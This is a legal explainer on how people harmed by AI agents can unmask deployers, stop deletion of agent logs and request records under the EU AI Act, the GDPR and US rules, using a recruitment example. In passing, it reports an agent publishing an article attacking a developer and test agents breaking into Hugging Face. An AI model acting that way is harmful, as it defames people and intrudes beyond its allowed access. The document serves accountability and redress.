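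According to ComplexDiscovery's *Ninth Circuit vacates Amazon injunction; AI agent logs emerge as eDiscovery issue*, the court considered the user to be the one accessing Amazon under the federal and California anti-hacking laws because of how the product is designed. The user's browser communicates with Amazon, while the Assistant reads the screen and passes instructions along. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Amazon had argued that the Assistant acts on its own under the direction of Perplexity's servers, which would make the access Perplexity's. The court rejected this argument on the record before it.

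The ruling is narrow. It concerns a preliminary injunction, so the judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to succeed, and the case continues in the district court. They acknowledged that a more autonomous design could present different facts. They also left open whether the company behind an agent might be liable in contract or tort in other settings, so the ruling does not necessarily rule out an injured person's negligence claim against that company.

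If the user is the one who acted, the user may be the right defendant, but part of the record may be on the agent company's servers, where the user can't get it. ComplexDiscovery describes a design in which credentials stay on the user's device while information from the screen goes to Perplexity. An injured person may therefore need to request information from the agent company twice, first for the user's name and later for the company's part of the log. This raises the separate problem of getting evidence from a company that is not a defendant.

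### Court orders that name an unknown deployer

American courts allow a plaintiff to sue an unnamed defendant, usually called John Doe, and then subpoena a company that knows the name. An agent has no registered legal identity of its own, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out, so the Doe in the complaint should be the unknown deployer, not the agent's account. In federal court, the parties must normally confer before either can demand evidence. That is impossible when one is unknown, so the plaintiff must ask the judge for permission to start early and show good cause.

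Many federal courts, especially in California, apply the test from *Columbia Insurance Co. v. Seescandy.com* (1999). The plaintiff must:

- describe the defendant specifically enough for the court to see that this is a real person or organisation it has power over;
- list the steps already taken to find them;
- show that the claim could survive a motion to dismiss;
- explain what information the subpoena would seek, from whom, and why it is likely to identify the defendant.

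Courts require more from a plaintiff who wants to identify a defendant when the alleged wrong is anonymous speech, which the US Constitution protects. Under *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), an influential New Jersey decision, the plaintiff must try to notify the anonymous speaker, set out the exact statements and produce evidence for each element of the claim. The court then weighs the strength of the case against the right to speak anonymously. Shambaugh would probably have faced a similar test if he had sued for defamation. It seems unsettled whether a deployer who says the agent wrote the article unprompted can claim a speaker's protection for it.

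One subpoena is often not enough. GitHub might supply only an email address and a network address. The network address leads to a cloud company, which may have a billing name. Each step takes weeks, while logs expire and the time limit for suing runs. Once that limit has passed, most federal appeals courts do not let a plaintiff add the defendant's real name merely because it was unknown before. California's state courts are more lenient if the plaintiff sued an unnamed "Doe" defendant in time and genuinely did not know the name.

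In England the injured person can get the name before suing anyone. The order takes its name from *Norwich Pharmacal v. Customs and Excise* (1973), in which a patent owner wanted to know who was importing a chemical that infringed its patent. Customs had the names and had done nothing wrong, but the House of Lords ordered it to disclose them. Judges now usually apply the conditions set out in *Mitsui v. Nexen* (2005):

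- Someone has arguably committed a wrong.
- The applicant needs the order to bring an action against that person.
- The company facing the order was mixed up in the wrong in a way that facilitated it, and is likely to have the necessary information.

Even then, the judge can refuse the order. In *Rugby Football Union v. Consolidated Information Services* (2012), the UK Supreme Court held that the order must be proportionate, and listed factors such as the strength of the claim, whether the information could be obtained another way, and the privacy of the people named.

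The company must have been mixed up in the wrong, not merely a witness to it. A cloud company that hosted the agent or a platform that carried its article would probably qualify, but a researcher who happened to find traces of the agent online would not. The applicant normally pays the company's costs and may try to recover them from the wrongdoer later. Since 2022, English procedural rules have allowed such applications against companies abroad if the applicant intends to sue in England and Wales, though the order may be hard to enforce there. Irish courts make similar orders but require very clear proof of wrongdoing. The Irish orders are useful because many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin.

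None of these orders can produce a name that nobody recorded. If the deployer used a throwaway email address and a prepaid card, the injured person may get records from every company in the chain and still not learn who the deployer was.

### Whom the rejected applicant should approach first

The applicant in the recruitment example is better off than Shambaugh because they know the employer's name, but they may not know who supplied the software or the model. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's technology regulator, lists model developers, toolmakers, platform providers, system providers, deployers and end users. Its working group warned that cost, time or trade secrecy may make it impractical to establish the full facts.

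Here is a reasonable order of approach:

| Order | Holder | What it probably holds | How to find the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staffing agency | The warning as it arrived, with headers | Applicant's name |
| 2 | Employer | Its own instructions, the application file, approvals and outgoing mail | Application number, and the message number from the agency |
| 3 | University's degree register | The agent's query and the answer it got | Applicant's name and the time of the check |
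| 4 | Vendor | Built-in instructions, tool calls and results, if it hosts the system | Session or call number from the employer |
| 5 | Model company | Service logs, if any survive | The vendor's or employer's account |

The applicant should contact the agency first, because it has the exact words of the warning, has little reason to alter them, and can forward the original quickly. The applicant should write to the employer the same day, since it controls most of the evidence and can say which companies supplied and hosted the system. If the employer won't name them, the EU's public database of high-risk systems may help, because the AI Act requires providers to register there. A private employer does not have to register its own use, so the applicant may find several possible vendors and be unable to tell which one supplied the system.

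The applicant contacts the register before the vendor because the register already has a relationship with them as a graduate, and its answer could quickly show whether the agent misread a correct record or received a wrong one. The vendor has no such relationship and will probably refer the applicant back to the employer.

The model company is last on the list because its service logs have probably expired and it would struggle to find an applicant by name in the vendor's traffic. It moves up if the vendor or employer has kept encrypted reasoning text that only the model company can read.

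## Working out how long the log must be kept and stopping its deletion

Most logs are deleted automatically after a set period. In the recruitment example, the model company's copy has probably been deleted before the applicant hears of the false record. The EU AI Act requires the employer and the vendor to keep their copies for at least six months, in this case until 10 July 2028, which is 51 days after the applicant learns of the harm. After that they may delete the log without breaking the Act, so the applicant has those 51 days to give them a legal reason to keep it.

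### What the AI Act requires businesses to record and keep

Article 12 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be designed so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. It must be able to capture events that help identify risks and substantial changes, help the provider monitor the product after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change this wording.

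These purposes do not include helping an injured person prove a claim. So a log that omits the words of the warning, as it would under OpenTelemetry's defaults, could still comply with the Act.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd by comparing it with a database. The log of such a system must record at least:

- the date and time at which each use started and ended;
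- the database against which the system checked its input;
- the input that led to a match;
- the people who verified the result.

The last item matters because Article 14 normally bars a deployer from acting on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Someone wrongly turned away from a shop after a face match should therefore be able to find out who confirmed the match, if they can get the log. The Act has no such list for recruitment, so the log may not identify the recruiter who approved the applicant's rejection.

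Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires of them.

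Six months is a minimum, and the "appropriate" period may be longer. An applicant could argue that a recruitment log should be kept for at least as long as the time limit for a discrimination claim, because otherwise it could be deleted while a claim is still possible. No court has ruled on this, since the duty has not taken effect. The Act doesn't state when the six months begin, though the natural reading is the day the system made the entry.

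Both articles cover only logs "under their control", and the Act does not define control. The employer controls the log if it runs the vendor's software on its own servers. If the vendor hosts the software, the vendor controls the log, and arguably the employer does too if it can export the log or choose how long it is kept. The model company normally falls outside both articles because it is neither the provider nor the deployer of the recruitment system. However, its contract with the vendor must set out the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply with the Act, and the applicant's lawyer could ask whether that includes logs.

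The rules may also fail to cover logs that were never created. Article 12 requires that the system be able to log, and Article 26(6) requires the deployer to keep the logs the system generates, but neither explicitly requires the deployer to leave logging on. A deployer that switched it off would probably breach its separate duty to follow the provider's instructions for use, if those instructions call for logging.

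A business that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, but the injured person receives none of that money. The vendor must also keep the system's technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years. Long after the log of what the agent did to the applicant is gone, this documentation can show how the vendor designed the agent.

### Which agents these duties cover, and from when

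Most agents fall outside these duties, which apply only to high-risk systems. These include systems for listed uses, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The agent that published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh was contributing code, and Perplexity's Comet Assistant was shopping, neither of which is a listed use. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and the Act excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market. It also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and imposes no duties on people who use an agent in their private lives. If one traveller's booking agent cancels another traveller's ticket, the Act doesn't require anyone to keep a log.

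A provider can also decide that its system is not high-risk, even though its use is on the high-risk list, because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must still register the system in the EU database, because lawmakers rejected a proposal to remove that requirement, according to the law firm Cooley. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and an agent that judges job applicants almost certainly profiles them.

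*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so in December 2026 Articles 19 and 26(6) do not yet require anyone to keep a log.

AI in machinery will come under separate but equivalent requirements, which the European Commission must add to the EU's Machinery Regulation so that they apply by 2 August 2028. The new law's preamble lists the provider's duty to keep logs among the requirements to carry over, but not the deployer's. If a factory robot injures a worker, the robot's manufacturer, but not the factory, may therefore have been required to keep a log.

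The rule for systems already on the market may matter more than either date. Under the amended Article 111(2), if a provider put a high-risk system on the market before the duties started, the Act covers it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the preamble, the date that counts is when the first unit of that type and model went on sale, so one early sale can also exempt unchanged units sold later. In the recruitment example, the duties apply because the vendor first sold its system after 2 December 2027. If it had sold one copy to another employer in November 2027, the applicant's employer could have installed an unchanged copy the following January, or even in 2030, and the Act would not have required either the vendor or the applicant's employer to keep the logs for six months. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

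It is unclear how long an agent counts as unchanged, because the regulation does not specify whether a new model is a significant change in design. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists three versions of its Fable model dated between June and November 2026, and a vendor that keeps up with such releases replaces the core of its product several times a year. A new model probably should count as a significant change if it judges applicants differently, but a vendor could argue that it had only replaced a component. An applicant who is told that the system is too old for the Act should ask for the date of the first sale and a list of the changes since.

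### Other retention rules and the model companies' terms

California requires employers to keep these records for much longer. The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) describes rules, in force since 1 October 2025, that require employers to keep employment records, including automated-decision data, for at least four years. According to J. J. Keller, a publisher of compliance guidance, the previous period was two years, and the duty extends to employers' agents such as hiring firms. CalChamber's *California Modifies Employment Discrimination Regulations to Include Automated-Decision Systems* lists applications, referral records and selection criteria among the records employers must keep. An instruction such as "invite applicants who hold the required degree" is presumably a selection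 criterion, so the California rule probably covers part of the agent's prompt as well as its output. A Californian who learned of a rejection after 131 days would still have more than three and a half years before the employer could delete the records.

Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions sets a three-year minimum for keeping records, but the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* describes that minimum as covering the records necessary to demonstrate compliance. A company might be able to demonstrate compliance without the full log of one applicant's rejection. US federal rules have long required most employers to keep application records for one year.

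Model companies' contracts set much shorter retention periods. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives 30 days for the inputs and outputs of customers who build on its models. Anthropic keeps content for up to two years if its classifiers flag it as breaking the usage policy, but they are unlikely to flag a mistaken job rejection. Google's *Additional usage policies* gives 55 days for prompts, context and outputs sent through its Gemini developer service. For most of its own models on Google Cloud, Google logs prompts only if its classifiers detect suspicious activity, keeps them for up to 90 days, and by default exempts customers that have negotiated a master agreement. Google could therefore keep the same prompt for 55 days or not log it at all, depending on how the vendor bought access to the model.

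A copy of the agent's working data could still exist in May if the vendor had used the part of OpenAI's developer service built for agents. OpenAI keeps that data until the customer deletes it, even if the customer has a zero-retention arrangement for other services.

Under a zero-retention arrangement, the model company keeps no prompts or responses once it has processed a request. This makes misuse harder to detect, because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had imposed 30-day retention on business customers of its most capable models, while OpenAI was testing a way to avoid retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the method. The content stays in storage that the customer controls, automated systems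 check it for patterns of misuse, and OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of an alert. By November, Anthropic also had a temporary zero-retention option for eligible customers and planned to let customers hold the monitoring data themselves.

Zero retention is less harmful to an injured person than it sounds, because the model company would usually have deleted its copy within weeks anyway and the agent software's own log is unaffected. Customers who use OpenAI's new method must set up their own storage, so some may keep more than before. But the deployer or vendor then holds the only copy, so the injured person has nothing to compare it with.

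The table applies these periods to a record made on 10 January 2028. The American rules would not bind an employer in the EU, and the companies may change their terms before then.

| Rule or terms | Period | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-retention arrangement | None after processing | 10 January 2028 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, standard terms for developers | Up to 30 days | 9 February 2028 |
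| Google, Gemini developer service | 55 days | 5 March 2028 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | At least six months | 10 July 2028 |
| US federal rules on application records | One year | 10 January 2029 |
| Colorado, compliance records | At least three years | 10 January 2031 |
| California, automated employment decisions | At least four years | 10 January 2032 |

### The preservation letter

The applicant should send a preservation letter to the employer on 20 May, and to the vendor as soon as they know its name. In the letter, they should warn the recipient to expect a claim and ask it to stop deleting the relevant records. In the United States, a party must preserve evidence once it reasonably anticipates a lawsuit, and the letter helps to prove when that duty began. Civil-law countries in the EU generally have no equivalent duty before a case begins. A letter is still useful there because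 a business that deletes the log after receiving one will have trouble justifying the deletion to a judge, and EU law sometimes allows a court to presume facts against a defendant who withholds evidence.

A request for "all relevant documents" may not make anyone at the employer think of the agent. Susskind (2026), in *Discoverability of AI Data*, advises lawyers to mention generative AI expressly in these letters, and ComplexDiscovery recommends listing agents alongside email and chat. The applicant's letter should name:

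- the rejection and the warning of 10 January 2028, with the application number and the message number that the staffing agency can supply;
- the vendor's and employer's instructions to the agent as they stood that day, with their version history;
- the full transcript, including reasoning text (even if encrypted), the content and result of each tool call, blocked or failed attempts, and the transcripts of any helper agents;
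- any archive that the software made before it replaced older messages with a summary;
- each human approval, and what the recruiter could see when giving it;
- the documents the agent read, including the certificate and the degree register's answer;
- the versions of the model and the software, and the retention settings in force.

The letter should ask the employer to suspend automatic deletion of these records, because a system can still delete them on schedule after the employer has promised to keep them. It should also ask the employer to forward the request to the vendor and the model company, and to confirm within a week or so who holds each record and when it would otherwise be deleted. If the transcript contains encrypted reasoning text, the model company also needs to keep the means to decrypt it.

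An injured person who acts within days may still save the model company's own copy of the log from deletion. They can write to OpenAI, for example, and ask it to use the exception in its terms for protecting others from harm, though OpenAI does not have to agree.

### Asking for restriction under the GDPR

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies here to the employer as the "controller", the business that decides why and how to use personal data. Under Article 18(1)(c), the applicant can require the employer to restrict its use of their personal data if the employer no longer needs the data but the applicant needs it for a legal claim. The employer must then keep storing the data, and may otherwise use it only with the applicant's consent, for legal claims or on a few other grounds.

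Under this wording, the employer could reply in May that it still needs the log, so the right has not yet arisen. The applicant should therefore ask for the restriction to begin when the employer would otherwise delete the data. They should also cite Article 18(1)(a), which lets someone who disputes the accuracy of data have it restricted while the controller checks it. An entry that falsely accuses someone of faking a degree qualifies.

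The employer has one month to respond and can take two more if the request is complex. If it receives the request on 20 May, its answer is due by 20 June, or by 20 August with the extension. The later date is almost six weeks after the six-month minimum ends, so the applicant should ask for immediate confirmation that deletion has stopped. If none has come by mid-June, the applicant should go to a court or the data protection authority, which can order the restriction.

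The applicant should not ask the employer to erase the false accusation in the same letter, because the employer could comply by destroying the best evidence. Asking for a correction carries a similar risk unless the applicant also asks the employer to keep a copy of the original entry.

Privacy law generally doesn't oblige employers to delete the log, although some will reply that it does. Article 17(3)(e) of the GDPR exempts data needed for legal claims from the right to erasure. The right to restriction covers only personal data about the person who asks. That includes the false entry and the agent's reasoning about the applicant, but probably not the general instructions the employer gave the agent, so the applicant also needs the preservation letter. A company such as Hugging Face cannot use this right, because the GDPR protects only natural persons.

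### Court orders and the 2025 order against OpenAI

If the employer refuses or does not answer, the applicant can ask a court to order preservation. A French judge can order measures to preserve evidence before a lawsuit begins if the person asking has a legitimate reason. Other EU countries have their own procedures, some narrower.

The best-known order to preserve AI logs came from a federal court in New York, where The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and set apart the output logs it would otherwise delete. These included conversations that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that people had a right to have erased under privacy laws (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025, *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*). One concern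 was that the logs left after deletion might not be a representative sample. OpenAI told its customers that the order did not affect those with zero-retention agreements.

OpenAI objected that the order violated its users' privacy. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Case Amplifies Legal Tension Between Discovery, Privacy* describes the proportionality test that American courts apply to requests for evidence. A judge weighs factors such as the importance of the issues and the money at stake against the burden of complying. A few days after making the order, Judge Wang declined to reconsider it because she thought it was too early to decide what was proportionate. A district judge upheld the order in June.

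The duty to preserve new logs lasted about four and a half months. On 9 October the court approved an agreement that ended it as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to retain the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving data from certain accounts, which the parties identified by domain.

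An injured person can usually ask for much less. The publishers' order covered the conversations of millions of strangers because the publishers did not know which ones mattered, while the applicant wants one session from one day. This narrower request answers most of the privacy objection, and it should cost the company little if it can pause deletion for a single account. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build controls that can pause deletion by user, region or product line. A deployer that has done so will find it hard to argue that the applicant's request is a burden.

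The case is less helpful to the applicant in other respects. OpenAI was a defendant, whereas the model company in the recruitment example probably would not be. The final agreement also excluded European requests, so an American court's order may not cover the data of an applicant in the EU.

Public authorities can also require companies to preserve records. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, can require a business it directly supervises to keep all the data and documents that the office considers necessary to check compliance. Cooley explains that this supervision covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. An agent that OpenAI builds on its own model could therefore be covered, but the vendor's recruitment agent is not. In the United States, police and prosecutors can require providers of communications and storage services to preserve records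 for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek a court order. How far this applies to model companies is unsettled. An injured person can't use either power directly, but someone with evidence of a crime can report it early, as Hugging Face did, which may delay the log's deletion.

### Sanctions for lost logs in American courts

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic evidence in US federal courts. A judge can act under it only if:

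- the party should have preserved the information because it was already in a lawsuit or should have expected one;
- the information is gone because the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it;
- nobody can restore it or replace it from another source.

If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm, such as letting the injured person tell the jury about the deletion. The judge may impose severe sanctions only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence, and even gross carelessness is not enough. The judge may then presume that the lost information was unfavourable to that party, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the whole case against that party.

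Suppose the applicant's case were in federal court and the employer's timer deleted the log on 11 July, seven weeks after the letter arrived. The employer had notice and did nothing, so the first two conditions are easy to meet. The third depends on which record is at issue. The staffing agency has the warning, so the employer's copy of that email is replaceable, but the reasoning text and the register's answer as the agent received it may exist nowhere else. The employer would probably face some curative measure. To get more than that, the applicant would have to persuade the judge that somebody left the timer running on purpose.

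Proving that a company let records be deleted to keep them out of evidence is difficult but possible. In litigation over Google's app store, Google had let employees decide whether to save internal chats, which were otherwise deleted after 24 hours. In 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had intended to keep the chats from being used as evidence. At Epic Games' trial later that year, he told the jury that it could infer that the missing chats were unfavourable to Google. A person harmed by an agent could make the same argument against a deployer that knows of a dispute and leaves a 30-day deletion timer running on the agent's log.

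If the log had expired before the letter arrived, the employer would have a better defence, because a business may delete records on a normal schedule until it has reason to expect a claim. The applicant could reply that the employer had a reason from the start, since a company that accuses someone of fraud and warns a staffing agency about them should perhaps expect a claim.

Rule 37(e) applies only to parties. The duty to preserve evidence applies to those who are in a lawsuit or expect to be, and a model company that handles millions of requests has no reason to foresee a dispute between an employer and a job applicant. ComplexDiscovery says a preservation letter may persuade an outside company to keep its logs but doesn't bind it, and that compelling it generally takes a subpoena or a court order in a pending case. If the deployer stops deleting its own logs, the model company's deletion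 schedule still runs. The injured person also can't easily sue the model company for destroying evidence. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not recognise such a claim against a non-party, under its Supreme Court's 1999 decision in *Temple Community Hospital v. Superior Court*.

The quickest way to get the model company's copy is therefore often through its customer, the vendor. The vendor has an account and a contract with the model company, so it can export the data or ask the company to keep it on the day the applicant's letter arrives. A subpoena may take longer than the 30 days the log has left. If the vendor had a contractual right to the logs and let them expire after it should have expected a claim, a federal judge may treat their loss as the vendor's failure to preserve evidence.

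## Asking for the records without going to court

An injured person in the EU can ask for part of an agent's log without a lawyer, a lawsuit or a fee. The GDPR entitles people to a copy of the personal data that a business holds about them, and the AI Act entitles them to an explanation of certain decisions. Neither law entitles them to the log itself, but for the applicant in the recruitment example, a request to the employer is probably the cheapest way to get the exact wording of the agent's false accusation. The applicant can send the request on 20 May with the preservation letter.

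### Which entries are the applicant's personal data

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person can ask a controller (here the employer) whether it is processing their personal data, and can obtain that data and certain facts about the processing. The main ruling on logs is *Case C-579/21* (2023) of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), usually called Pankki S after the bank involved. The court interprets "personal data" broadly, to include opinions and assessments. Information counts if its content, purpose or effect links it to an identifiable person. A line of reasoning text that accuses the applicant of faking a degree is therefore personal data, even though it is false and a machine wrote it.

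| Entry for 10 January 2028 | Is it the applicant's personal data? |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Generally not, because they apply to every applicant |
| Reasoning text about the applicant | Yes |
| Query to the degree register, and its answer | Yes, but the employer would have to remove another graduate's details if the agent opened the wrong file |
| Rejection and warning | Yes |
| Human approval | Yes, but the recruiter's name is also the recruiter's personal data |
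| Encrypted reasoning text | Probably, though the employer cannot read it |

An employer could try to narrow this list by citing *YS and Others* (2014), where the court held that the legal analysis in an immigration official's note on an asylum or residence application was not the applicant's personal data, although the facts about the applicant were. But in *Nowak* (2017) the court held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam script were the candidate's personal data. An agent's verdict on a certificate is much closer to an examiner's comment than to an analysis of a statute.

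The encrypted reasoning text is harder to obtain. The vendor and the model company normally handle the data on the employer's behalf, and the GDPR says their contracts must require them to help the employer answer access requests, so the employer should at least ask for a readable version. But Anthropic's documentation describes no way for customers to obtain the raw text, and the court has not decided whether an employer must supply data that only the model company can decrypt.

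### What the copy must contain

In *F.F. v CRIF* (C-487/21, 2023), an Austrian man asked CRIF, a credit information agency, for a copy of his data, including emails and database extracts that contained it. CRIF sent him a summary. The court held that a copy must reproduce the data faithfully and in full, so a general description is not enough. A controller must supply extracts or entire documents only when the person needs them to understand the data or to use their rights under the GDPR.

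Under this ruling, the applicant can insist on the exact words of the warning. The employer can't just reply that its system "recorded a concern about qualifications". The CJEU restated the ruling in Pankki S and added that context is essential where data come from other data or from an empty field. In the recruitment example, if the register returned nothing because of a misspelt name, and the agent concluded that the degree was fake, the applicant needs to see both the empty answer and the search that produced it.

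Pankki S concerned a log of who had looked at a person's data. J.M., an employee and customer of the Finnish bank, learned that colleagues had opened his customer file several times in November and December 2013. In May 2018, after the bank had dismissed him, he asked who had opened it, when and why. The bank explained that its auditors had been checking for a conflict of interest, because someone with his surname owed money to a customer he advised. It refused to name the employees. Finland's data protection authority sided with the bank, reasoning that the log contained the employees' data, not his.

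The CJEU held that J.M. was entitled to the dates and purposes of the consultations. He could get the employees' names only if he needed them to exercise his rights effectively, and only after the employees' own rights had been taken into account. The court accepted that a controller may have to disclose a copy of the information in its log, partly because the log shows how often people consulted the data, which helps to check the controller's stated purpose.

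The ruling should apply to an agent's lookups, since the GDPR covers automated as well as human processing. An agent has no privacy of its own, so the employer can't use the bank's objection to withhold the agent's steps, but it could use the objection to protect the recruiter who approved the rejection. The applicant would then probably learn when someone approved it, and perhaps that person's role, but not their name.

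The applicant can send a similar request to the university that runs the degree register. Under Pankki S, the university should disclose when its system consulted or released the applicant's record and for what purpose. That would give the applicant a second account of the lookup, from an organisation with no stake in the rejection. The staffing agency is also a controller of the warning it received, so it must provide a copy.

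Article 15 can also help identify the businesses behind the agent. In *Österreichische Post* (C-154/21, 2023), the court held that a person can generally demand the names of the specific recipients of their data, not just categories such as "IT suppliers". A company can be a recipient even if it only handles the data on another company's behalf, so the term should cover the vendor and the model company as well as the staffing agency. An employer that sent the applicant's data to a software company would therefore probably be breaking the GDPR if it refused to name that company.

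### Deadlines, exceptions and a proposed change

The employer's deadline is 20 June, the same as for the restriction request, and it can extend this only if it tells the applicant before then and gives reasons. The first copy is free. The employer can refuse a request that is manifestly unfounded or excessive, but it has to prove this, and a request about one job application is unlikely to be either.

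The employer can withhold information to protect other people's rights, including their privacy and a business's trade secrets. According to the CJEU, it should share the data in a way that avoids harming those rights where possible, rather than refuse everything. For instance, it could black out another graduate's details and send the rest.

National laws can add exceptions. Germany has one for data that a business keeps only because a retention rule requires it, if providing access would take disproportionate effort and the business has technical safeguards against using the data for anything else. A German employer might invoke this exception for a log that it keeps only to satisfy the AI Act's six-month rule, though finding one job application in a searchable log would hardly take disproportionate effort.

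Under current law, an employer cannot refuse a request because the applicant only wants evidence for a lawsuit, though some will object on that ground. In *FT v DW* (C-307/22, 2023), a patient who suspected mistakes in dental treatment wanted the records in order to sue, and the court held that the dentist had to provide the first copy free whatever the patient's reason.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to change this by letting a controller refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The proposal was part of the same package as the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, but it has moved through the legislature separately and is not yet law. According to usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide from a German IT security company, agreement on the remaining parts of the package is likely in the first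 half of 2027, so a version of the proposal could apply by May 2028. The applicant should say in the request that they want to check the data and have any errors corrected. This is true, and it is a data protection purpose under both the current law and the proposal.

### When the employer must explain an automated decision

Under Article 15(1)(h), a controller that makes certain automated decisions must give people "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as copies of their data. The court explained what this requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic, but the company resisted, citing trade secrets.

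The court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The company might be able to satisfy the duty by telling her how far different data would have changed the result. The court also held that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the relevant authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets.

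A useful answer for the applicant might be that the agent searched the register under a misspelt name, found no match and treated this as proof of fraud, and that it would have invited the applicant if the name had been correct. But the employer writes this explanation after the event, and the applicant can't check it without the log entries behind it, so the request should ask for both the explanation and the entries.

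The duty clearly applies where the decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects. It may also apply where a recruiter approved the agent's finding without opening the file. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), the court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself where a lender "draws strongly" on it. An employer may still argue that the recruiter made the decision, which is one reason to ask what the recruiter saw.

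### What the AI Act gives the person affected

A deployer that uses a high-risk system from the Act's list to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that it is doing so. The applicant should therefore have known about the agent from the start. The Act gives them no express right to the log, but after the decision they can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision (Article 86). They can also complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act (Article 85).

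Article 86 covers a decision that a deployer bases on the output of a listed high-risk system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even when a recruiter made the decision using the agent's output. Because it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, an employer might respond to a request under either law by referring the applicant to the other. The applicant can avoid this by citing both laws in the same request.

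The rejection is plainly a decision. The warning to the staffing agency is less clearly one, because the employer could call it a message sent after the decision. The article also sets no deadline for the explanation and does not specify its form. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. That is a sensible reading, but BEUC campaigned for the right, and a deployer's lawyers will probably offer less.

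It is unclear when Article 86 takes effect. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), gives the date as 2 August 2026, and the 2026 amendments did not postpone the article itself. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), they did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, when the logging duties also start. A job applicant rejected in December 2026 can ask for an explanation under Article 86, but until the classification rules apply, the employer has a strong argument that no system is legally high-risk.

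The text published by Osborne Clarke exempts older systems from "this Regulation", not just from the logging rules. On that wording, an employer using an unchanged system first sold in November 2027 would not owe the applicant an explanation under Article 86. The GDPR has no such exemption, so an access request would still work.

### What the authorities can get instead

The Act is much more generous to public authorities:

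| Article | Who can use it | What it provides | Effect of the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | Competent authorities | The provider's documentation, and the logs under its control | Same wording; starts on 2 December 2027 for listed uses |
| 74 | Market surveillance authorities | Documentation and training data; source code as a last resort | Same access powers; in application since 2 August 2026 |
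| 77 | Bodies that protect fundamental rights | Information and documentation, through the market surveillance authority | Rewritten |
| 85 | Any person or organisation | A complaint | Same wording; the AI Office can now act on complaints about systems it supervises |
| 86 | A person affected by a decision | An explanation | Same wording; of little use before 2 December 2027 |

Article 21 covers only the provider's logs. An authority that wants the employer's copy can rely on the deployer's duty to cooperate and on Article 74, which extends the EU's general product-inspection powers to deployers. These powers include demanding documents and inspecting premises. Together, these provisions should allow the authority to obtain most of the log if anyone has kept it.

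Before the amendments, Article 77 let bodies such as equality regulators request documentation that businesses keep under the Act. They must now send the request to the market surveillance authority, which has to obtain the material from the provider or deployer where necessary, but they can request "information" as well as documentation. According to the preamble to the amendments, these bodies also keep any power they have under other laws to question a business directly.

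An equality body could help if the misspelt name is a sign of a wider problem, such as the agent regularly failing to match names transliterated from Arabic or Greek. One applicant's log would not reveal this. If the documentation is not enough to show whether the system breaks the law, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system.

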